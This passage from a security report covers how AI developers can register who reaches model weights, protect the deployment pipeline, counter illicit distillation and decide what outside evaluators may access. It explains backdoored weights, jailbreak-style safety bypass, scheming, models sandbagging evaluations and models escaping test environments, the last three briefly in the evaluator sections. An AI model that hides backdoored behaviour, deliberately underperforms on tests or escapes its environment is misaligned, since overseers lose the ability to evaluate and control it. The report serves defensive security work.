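At the third level, RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. A host can store an encrypted file without being able to read it, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and the host's technicians control the machines that run it. To close this gap, RAND turns at its fourth level to confidential computing, which is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a machine processes them. In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it an important next step, though RAND judged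 it not yet ready for production use.

Until such protection covers every machine that runs the model, the register should list the host as an administrator. A contract that forbids the host's staff to look at the weights is useful evidence to attach to the entry, but it does not remove their ability to do so. The dispute over Anthropic's policy shows that people can disagree about how far a developer's security promises extend to its hosts.

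A large developer uses several hosts, and may use different ones for training, development and public service. The second intrusion at Fireworks AI came through the provider of its development machines, which a register covering only the machines that serve customers would have left out.

### Suppliers of hardware, software and services

The register needs to list only suppliers whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive materials, because listing every supplier would make it too long to maintain. This test comes from RAND's third security level, which requires any such supplier to be as secure as the developer itself.

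Software suppliers can reach the weights more often than their contracts suggest. Any outside code built into a program that loads the weights runs alongside them, whether it came from a large company or a volunteer. RAND recommends that programs with access to the weights use as little outside code as possible, and only well-established code. The register can list the components of those few programs and leave the rest to an ordinary software inventory.

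Hardware suppliers may have access before delivery, and also afterwards through software updates and repairs. A firm that removes old equipment also belongs in the register if the equipment ever held weights. RAND cites several companies that got rid of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

Service suppliers are the most varied group. RAND describes the third level as covering the full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, intruders first compromised a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach more sensitive areas, including customers' data. For an AI developer, comparable suppliers include whoever runs its login service, stores its logs or maintains the cooling in its data centres.

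### Copies outside the main store

Each of these entries refers to a particular copy of the weights, and a developer may not know how many copies it has. RAND describes two ways extra copies arise. People make some deliberately, such as backups or a research team's local copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them well. Others remain by accident, such as old checkpoints or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete, and may exist without anyone knowing.

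Extra copies of the weights are a common gap because people usually make them for good reasons. Training software saves checkpoints, and researchers copy a model to the machine where they need it. Deleting the copies afterwards doesn't help anyone's project, so people easily leave it undone. Organisations outside AI have had the same problem. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. At Uber, intruders reached user data through backups in a less secure environment outside the live service.

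The list also includes everyone who can read an extra copy of the weights. Suppose 20 people can read the main store, and 60 technicians uninvolved in research can read a backup system that contains the same model. Up to 80 people can then read the weights, so limiting the main store to 20 has little effect. RAND says more generally that even comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

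This explains the order of RAND's most urgent recommendations. The first is a security plan based on a comprehensive threat model. The next two are to centralise all copies of the weights in a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to authorise fewer people to reach them. RAND believed that a developer could complete most of the urgent measures within about a year if it gave them priority. In 2024, it found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them.

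Centralising the weights comes first because many other controls depend on it. A developer can't log or revoke access to a copy it doesn't know about. Cutting the number of people with access then protects against outsiders as well as disloyal staff, since an intruder who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. Centralising mainly inconveniences researchers, who can no longer work on their own copies.

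RAND's rules on copying weights are stricter at its third security level than at its second. At the second, researchers may copy weights to another server if the same protections apply there and the security team either prevents improper copies or regularly searches for them. At the third, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. That approval can also create the copy's entry in the register.

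### The Google trade-secrets case

The best-documented case of an AI company's employee taking secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, though it did not involve weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer.

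The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models: its custom chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. The Justice Department's summary of the stolen secrets does not mention model weights.

On 20 August 2026 a federal judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the US government nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,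 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The ruling makes the case more worrying for a defender, because if one employee's disorganised effort could remove 2,000 pages over about eleven months, a developer can't assume that only a foreign intelligence service could do so. Prosecutors said that Ding abused "privileged access", so a register would have correctly listed him as someone with permission to read. The failure was at the boundary between Google's internal network and an account that Ding controlled. Although a register can't stop an authorised person from copying a document, it can show how many people could do what Ding did and which of them no longer need their access for work.

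### Know-how

A developer that registered access only to its weights would have had no entry for anything Ding took. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND researchers in July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this gap by studying the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These "algorithmic insights" include ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it more efficiently. They exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

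Such insights are commercially valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 per year. A competitor that obtained a year's worth of these improvements could match a result with roughly a third of the computing power.

Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different people. Weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight can improve several generations of models. Applying it requires computing power, data and engineers, though a thief without them might still sell the insight to someone who has them.

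Insights need their own entries because they have no single location. A training method might exist in code, an internal document, slides for the company's leadership and the memories of the people who developed it. Even the most valuable insights can be small. Participants in the study's workshop noted that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

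The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 in RAND's study of model weights. Its experts rated attacks through people, and through weaknesses in the developer's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from amateurs to leading states. Employees who say too much at a conference or a party are a major risk that technical controls alone can't prevent. These ratings reflect the judgement of 20 experts, so they are a better guide to which routes a register should include than to how often anyone uses them.

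Eavesdropping is one such route. OpenAI reported a listening device in October 2026. A microphone is of little use for copying weights but could pick up an insight that takes two minutes to explain. RAND's third security level for weights includes routine searches for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly, as part of data-centre security. Researchers mostly discuss ideas in offices and meeting rooms, so a developer that wants to protect know-how has to search those too.

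Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal information classification, an insider-threat programme and network separation. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of their measures may be impossible without government help. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it.

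A developer can choose different levels for the two assets, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. The levels for insights depend on the weights being suitably protected too, partly because someone who can read the weights may work out some of the methods behind them.

Compartmentalisation restricts everyday work, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Protecting ideas is more restrictive than protecting a file, because researchers make progress by talking to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not specify which insights deserve protection, and they call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. A developer should therefore register the few insights whose loss would matter most, and accept that the rest will circulate.

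For each insight, the entry should record the forms in which it exists, who knows all of it and who knows only part, whether outsiders could infer it from the finished model, and when it is likely to lose its value. The last item is necessary because people keep their know-how when they leave, so a former employee should stay listed until the insight is public or obsolete.

### A specimen register

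The register below uses only public information, so it combines several companies and has many gaps. Three entries rely on OpenAI's October 2023 statement, reported in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", and that third parties used its most capable models through an API.

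| Who | Asset | Kind of access | Basis and date | What the developer would still need to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weights of its unreleased models | Holds copies | OpenAI, October 2023, in VentureBeat | Which employees and programs can read each copy |
| Microsoft | The same weights | May receive copies | OpenAI, October 2023, in VentureBeat | Which staff administer the machines, and whether they could read the weights |
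| OpenAI's outside users | OpenAI's most capable models | Use through an API | OpenAI, October 2023, in VentureBeat | Which customers can also request fine-tuning |
| A contractor | Claude Mythos Preview | Use | Unauthorised use, April 2026 | Who else holds the contractor's credentials, and when the access ends |
| An early-access customer of Mistral | Weights of one model | Held a copy | Mistral's chief executive, January 2024 | Which of the customer's employees could read it |
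| A Google software engineer | Designs of chips, software and network hardware | Read | Justice Department, January 2026 | How many others could read the same documents |

Every entry in this short list becomes doubtful with age unless somebody checks it. OpenAI's statement, for example, was more than three years old by December 2026, and a security team could not rely on it without asking whether other companies now hold copies.

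A team can find stale or missing entries by comparing the register with the permissions in the company's systems and the logs of who has used them. Anyone with permission but no entry is missing from the register, while an entry without a matching permission is out of date, probably because the person has left or changed jobs. Someone who has both but has not used the access for six months may not need it. If the logs show activity by an account that has neither, the team should treat it as a possible intrusion until it finds an explanation.

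That comparison works only for systems the team already knows about. To find the others, the team can search the network for files large enough to be weights and check the number of copies against the register. It can also go through the company's payments to suppliers, since a firm that maintains servers will send invoices even if nobody has listed it. Interviews help with emergency access and know-how, which leave few traces on the network or in payment records.

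Some warning signs are visible in the register itself. If every entry has the same date, somebody probably copied the list from a login system and has not looked at it since. A register that only grows suggests that nobody removes permissions. One that omits backups, lawyers and the cooling contractor probably covers only researchers and engineers.

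## Mapping the deployment pipeline

The deployment pipeline is the series of steps between training a model and customers using it. Engineers move the model several times, convert it to another format and often hand it to other companies. Mapping these steps shows where somebody could copy, replace or damage the model.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Secrecy at each step depends on who could copy the weights. Integrity depends on whether the model in service is the one the developer approved, and availability on whether the service would survive the loss of a file, a machine or a supplier. Each needs a separate check because a precaution that protects one may not help another, or may weaken it. Encryption stops a thief from reading the weights but doesn't stop anybody from deleting them. Spare copies in other data centres keep the service running after a fire, but they also give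 a thief more places to steal the weights from.

RAND's 2024 study covers only theft, so a threat model based on it alone would omit the case of an employee who replaces the public model with a checkpoint saved before safety training. No weights would leave the company, so defences against theft would not detect the swap. RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code would still help, but the study gives developers no reason to check which model is running. Later work also covers sabotage. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

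*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, defines weight integrity as keeping weights free of unauthorised or secret changes during training and use. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. A model with a backdoor could answer almost every question normally, so developers can't rely on customer complaints to reveal it.

### From storage to the servers

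The table follows a typical model through the pipeline. "Change" includes replacing the model with another version.

| Step | Can read the weights | Can use the model | Can change what customers get | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Programs that fetch the model; storage administrators | Nobody | Anyone who can write to the store | Between training systems and the store |
| Conversion | Conversion software and its maintainers | Staff who test the result | The same maintainers, and authors of any outside code they use | Between the store and the conversion tools |
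| Release approval | Nobody needs to | Testers | Approvers, and anyone who can override them | Between the team that built the model and the people who release it |
| Inference servers | Serving software, its maintainers and machine administrators | The API, on customers' behalf | Staff who install versions; programs that share the machine | Between the approved release and the machine that loads it |
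| Cloud partner | The partner's administrators, unless hardware prevents it | The partner's customers | The partner's deployment staff | Between two companies |
| Customer's site | The customer's administrators | The customer's staff | The customer's administrators | At the handover |
| Public API | Nobody | Anyone with an account | Staff who edit filters and standing instructions | Between a stranger's text and the developer's servers |

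When training ends, software saves the finished checkpoint to a central store and can calculate its hash, a short code computed from the whole file. If anyone alters even one weight, the hash changes, so staff can compare two short codes instead of terabytes of numbers. This check works only if people who can alter the model cannot also alter the recorded hash. The developer can also make the store write-once, which prevents anyone from altering a saved file but takes more storage space, because every correction needs a new file.

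Engineers usually convert a checkpoint before serving it. They might store each weight in one byte instead of two, which shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to one, and divide the file among several processors. The conversion software reads every weight and writes a new file, so whoever controls it can both copy and alter the model. A developer that uses an outside conversion service gives that control to another company, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore includes such services in its threat model.

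Conversion also changes the hash, even when nothing has gone wrong, so a developer that tested the original checkpoint can't confirm that the served file is the same model just by comparing hashes. It can test the converted version instead, which delays the release but examines the model customers will use. Or it can keep a signed record of which original produced which converted file, which is faster but requires trusting the conversion software. Sending the same questions to both versions is an easy extra check. Rounding normally causes small differences between their answers, so this check would expose a swapped model more reliably than a subtle alteration.

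The people who approve a release need the hash of the weights, the test results and a description of how the model should behave, but they don't need to read the weights themselves. *AI Integrity* recommends logs that show who approved a deployment, what testing was done and what behaviour the developer intended. Without a record of the intended behaviour, an investigator who found the model behaving oddly months later could not tell whether the developer had intended it.

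Requiring two approvers without exception slows down urgent repairs. A developer can limit the delay by approving a fallback version in advance, which staff can restore within minutes if a new release fails. The developer should also withdraw approval from older versions, since an intruder would most like to bring back the one with the weakest safeguards. Staff can find models that skipped the process by checking whether every model in service has an approval.

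After a model is approved, the inference servers fetch it and load it into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) examines this step in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The paper describes a check that runs once, when the server starts. The file then stays in storage shared with other programs in the same group, so relying on the check means trusting those programs and the people who administer them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* identifies a similar gap between checking a model on an ordinary processor and running it on a graphics processor.

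A developer can narrow these gaps by keeping unrelated programs off the servers and repeating the check while the model is in service, as *AI Integrity* recommends. Reading a one-terabyte model for each check takes 100 seconds at ten gigabytes a second, which matters if the company is adding servers to meet a sudden rise in demand. Servers also can't start if the central store is unreachable. A local copy at each site solves that problem but gives the security team more copies to protect.

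Checking the weights does not cover the software around them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and other devices, cites researchers who compromised 261 of 320 apps through the software that prepares images for the model, without needing to know anything about the model itself. A frontier developer has comparable software, which adds standing instructions to a customer's text or filters the model's answers. Changes to this software need the same approval and records as changes to the weights.

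### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a server check who vouched for a file and whether it has changed. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This works even if an intruder controls the file's storage, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for a different file without the secret key.

However, a signature "verifies provenance, not intent", as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* puts it. Any file signed with the same key will pass, including last year's model or one meant for another product. The server therefore also needs a record of the exact hash of the version approved for release. Staff have to update this record with every release, and anyone who can edit it can change which model customers get, so the record is also an asset to protect.

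Many operators don't have these checks. Established tools can verify software packaged in the standard container format, but according to the same paper, the usual practice is to fetch models as loose files from cloud storage or a public platform, without that protection. This finding is about a common open-source system and may not describe frontier developers' own pipelines. It is more relevant to a customer or partner that runs a copy of the model on standard tools.

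*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes verifying signatures every time a model passes from one system to another, and refusing to run anything unsigned. Each converted or fine-tuned version would carry a signed link to the version it came from. The same approach suits the programs that handle the model. If the developer signs its conversion tools and records which tool version produced each file, it can find every affected model when a supplier reports a compromised component. However, a lost key or missing signature can stop a legitimate release, so strict checking improves integrity at some risk to availability.

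A signature made after training can't show that the training was sound. To cover training as well, *AI Integrity* suggests storing a snapshot at every step, possibly with the data and settings used. For a two-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 200,000 terabytes. The paper acknowledges that a scalable method needs more research and that auditing is harder because training doesn't give identical results each time. For now, a developer can more realistically sign the checkpoints it already saves and log every change to the training code and data.

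### Cloud partners and customers' own sites

Some cloud companies sell access to a developer's model through their own platforms. Customers have accounts with the cloud company, so the developer may not know who they are or see what they ask. The developer can require the cloud company to report suspicious use and to run only approved versions of the model. These requirements may lengthen negotiations, and some customers will object to sharing their records. To check which version is running, the developer can open an ordinary account on the cloud company's platform, send a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those from its own service.

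The developer can check much less when a copy of the model runs on a customer's own machines, and its filters apply only if the customer installs them and leaves them on. A model can also still be altered after delivery. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, which concerns phones and other devices, describes alterations to models that their makers had already compiled and distributed. A data centre differs from a phone in many ways, but in both cases someone other than the developer controls the machine.

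A model copy at a customer's site keeps working when the developer's service fails, which is one reason to want it. But the developer can't force the customer to install a correction. If testing after release reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can add a safeguard to its public API the same day, while the customer's old copy may run unchanged for years.

The simplest defence is not to supply copies, but the developer then loses customers who can't send their data to an outside service, such as some hospitals and ministries. It could offer them a smaller or older model, whose loss would matter less. Another possibility is hardware that holds the weights in sealed form, though this would make it harder for customers to adapt the model to their own work. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-resistant module for weights, which the field still has to design and build, eighth in importance.

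Developers can also embed watermarks, which are detectable patterns in a model's outputs that might help trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. According to *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)*, fine-tuning can often weaken or remove watermarks, and they do not stop an altered model from running. A developer could instead require regular reports of the copy's hash, but a customer who had altered the model could falsify these reports unless protected hardware produced them. Without such hardware, the developer would probably learn of a problem from the customer or the public.

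### Distillation, extraction and theft

API customers can't read the weights, but the answers they receive are also valuable, because someone can use them to train another model. The API is therefore a separate access path that the developer opens deliberately.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. The trainer collects the teacher's answers y₁ to yₙ to a set of inputs x₁ to xₙ. Software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error:

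L(S(x₁), y₁) + … + L(S(xₙ), yₙ)

Here S(x) is the student's answer to an input, and L measures how far that answer is from the teacher's. The student is trained in the ordinary way, with the teacher's answers as the examples, and it can have a different architecture and far fewer weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and says developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

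Stealing the weights gives the thief the original model. Model extraction, in its narrower technical sense, uses a model's answers to reconstruct that model, either by recovering some of its weights or by imitating its behaviour as closely as possible. Distillation produces a different model, which may be strong in areas the trainer asked about, such as programming, and weak elsewhere.

People often use the terms loosely. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), for example, treats "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as the same thing. The difference affects which defences a developer should choose. A customer can still save answers after the weights are moved to an isolated network, and an engineer can copy a file even if the developer closes suspicious accounts. Someone who reads that a rival has "stolen" a model needs to know which of these happened before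 paying for a remedy.

Distillation, which copies one model's abilities into another, becomes a security problem when people do it secretly and without the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for large campaigns of this kind. A single request may be an ordinary programming question, and it doesn't reveal the campaign's scale, secrecy or lack of permission.

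The resulting models can be cheap and poorly safeguarded. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a student model trained on programming answers has no refusals to learn from, though its developer could add safeguards.

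### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware.

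American developers had already published some counts. In February Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it had disrupted further campaigns by seven China-based labs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone.

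The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. The number of exchanges is good evidence of effort, but not of how much of a finished model's ability came from the answers. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without them.

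Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek might have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details about individual models, but it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

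None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". In its full statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique, argues that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and objects to the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

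The ministry's comparison is weaker where Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to use, because permission is part of what separates ordinary distillation from illicit distillation. The comparison better supports the narrower point that using distillation does not in itself prove wrongdoing.

The accusation against Moonshot is the most disputed. The agencies allege that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. When Kratsios made a similar claim in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and mocked the idea of training a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Researchers interviewed that month also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot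 trained K3 on Fable's answers from the start, but it could still have used them to fine-tune the model after its main training.

The advisory describes answers obtained through accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so a developer could have kept its weights secret and still faced the same campaigns. A defender can draw this conclusion without settling how much these companies gained.

### Choices at the API

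The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with other companies. The agencies suggest monitoring for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and usage that is high for the subscription type.

Limits on individual accounts are a weak defence on their own. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), and a busy legitimate programmer could easily exceed that. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would drive away honest customers. The developer has to compare accounts with one another, which means keeping records for longer and giving customers less privacy. Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to create, but would also delay every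 new customer.

Altering the answers sent to suspected accounts makes the data they collect less useful, but if the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer receives worse answers without knowing it. Altering answers also deliberately breaks the rule that customers get the model the developer approved, so the measure needs its own approval, a record of which accounts it affects and a way to reverse it. More complaints about quality from affected accounts would suggest that the detection is flagging honest customers.

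Developers can also withhold a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic reports that unauthorised labs repeatedly try to obtain. But customers then lose a useful way to see why an answer went wrong. Developers can go further by restricting their strongest models to approved users. By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public. That is encouraging, but the misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview in April shows that an approved user's access can be used by someone else. Developers who restrict a model also give up most of the revenue that a general release would bring.

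Sharing information helps because no single company sees a whole campaign. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Sharing also involves legal work and delay, and it risks exposing customers' business to a competitor.

Anthropic found that labs buy transcripts for distillation from resellers, who often save their users' conversations without permission. The users' questions are genuine, so they don't look like distillation. The developer might notice only that one account serves many unrelated people, or that another lab's new model repeats peculiar phrases from the developer's model. Repeated phrases are weak evidence, since models also learn them from text posted online.

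## Deciding what outside evaluators may reach

Outside evaluators often need more access than customers get, so an evaluation can open access paths that the public API doesn't have. The developer has to decide which of these paths each test justifies.

### What evaluators do

RUSI's framework for this decision, by Hurel and colleagues, adds uplift studies to the usual tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. These studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

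Evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR measures how well models carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. Outside tests let a developer check its own results and use methods its staff may not know. They also give the public some reason to believe the results, since a company about to release a model has a commercial interest in finding it safe.

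### Why queries may not be enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed outside testing up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send a model text and read its answers. Evaluators can find many problems this way, but they can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question with probability p. An evaluator who asks the question n times will see no dangerous answer with probability:

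(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 1 time in 1,000, an evaluator who asks it 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Yet if a million customers each asked the same question once, they would get about a thousand dangerous answers.

A developer can help by showing the evaluator log-probabilities. To pick each token, a model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of these figures. Adding them up for the k tokens of a particular answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

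log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

The evaluator can then measure the probability of a one-in-a-thousand answer without waiting for it to appear. This works best for multiple-choice questions, because a model can word a longer answer in many ways.

Log-probabilities don't help with inputs that evaluators never think to try. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs by sampling, and that query-only methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. The table lists some questions, the access that helps answer each one, and the level Charnock and colleagues assign to that access.

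| What the evaluator wants to know | Access that helps | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something that it normally refuses to do? | A version without safety training, with filters switched off | AL1 |
| How likely is a particular answer? | Log-probabilities | AL2 |
| Could further training bring out a hidden ability? | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | AL2 |
| Why did a filter stop one request and allow another? | The filter's response to each request | AL2 |
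| Is the model deliberately doing badly on the test? | Activations, the numbers that pass between its layers | AL3 |

### Three access levels

The levels combine three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several versions, including checkpoints and one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; log-probabilities; filters' responses | All activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result); fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
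| Information | Standing instructions; sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | How the developer ran its internal tests; settings and tools of the finished service | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal test reports; data used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

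Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 might suit a release that depends on the evaluation's results.

The term "black-box" can mislead because it describes how little the evaluator sees of the model's workings, not how dangerous the answers are. At AL1 the evaluator may already be using a version that refuses nothing, so a developer that treated AL1 accounts like ordinary customer accounts would protect them too little.

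Developers can give evaluators "white-box" access without handing over a copy of the weights. An interface can return activations and gradients while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or the evaluator can work at the developer's offices. The access register needs to record who holds the weights as well as the access level, because an AL3 evaluator working through an interface may be less of a theft risk than a researcher with a copy on a laptop.

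Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place some items differently. For example, they put the standing instructions and the model's unedited reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A contract should list the items evaluators may reach, because a promise of "AL1 access" alone could lead to a dispute once testing begins.

### Seven types of access

RUSI's framework also sorts access by what the evaluator reaches.

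| Type | What it covers | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Answers, written reasoning, token scores, patterns of refusal | AL1 to AL3 |
| Model internals (read) | Weights, activations, architecture | AL2 and AL3 |
| Model internals (write) | Changes to weights, activations or safety controls | AL2 and AL3 |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, environment settings | AL1 to AL3 |
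| Training and evaluation data | Datasets, test results, threat models | AL1 to AL3 |
| Environment and scaffolding | Tools, code execution, network connections, credentials, filters | AL1 to AL3 |
| Compute and inference infrastructure | Servers, hardware and networks that run the model | AL2 and AL3 |

A register that covered only the weights would leave out several other assets, such as stored test results. Network connections also need care because some tested models have escaped their test environments.

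Most evaluations need several types of access. An evaluator testing whether a model can find software flaws might need queries, code execution and an isolated network, but not the training data. Listing the types separately lets the developer grant those three and refuse the rest.

### How RUSI rated the risks

Hurel and colleagues developed their ratings in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The 39 experts they consulted included evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier developers, and some of them reviewed drafts early in 2026. The framework, published in May 2026, therefore reflects the concerns of both developers and evaluators, though Google supported the project.

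It has seven categories of risk, plus one harmful outcome:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model, often through carefully worded requests (a "jailbreak").
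- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an intruder obtains an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** access stays open after the evaluation ends.
- **Weaponisation (the outcome):** someone uses the model's abilities to cause real harm.

The first definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of theft. Developers should distinguish distillation from weight theft when choosing defences, so they need to check which of the two a "model theft" rating refers to.

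Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary way of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps but is not the main way, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

These ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so a high rating for safety bypass and a medium one for theft don't mean the bypass would be worse. The developer still has to judge how much each would matter for the model in question, which may be a minor update or the most capable model it has ever trained.

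Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect people to revise them. The ratings are based on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and most of the examples come from fields other than model evaluation. For credential compromise, the example is the August 2025 theft of login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, which gave intruders access to other companies' customer data. The misuse of a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview is a closer parallel.

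### Comparing query access with write access

Suppose an evaluator asks to send a new model questions about dangerous chemistry, then asks to fine-tune it. The first request is for query access and the second is for write access to the model's internals. Hurel and colleagues rate them as follows.

| Risk | Query access | Write access |
|---|---|---|
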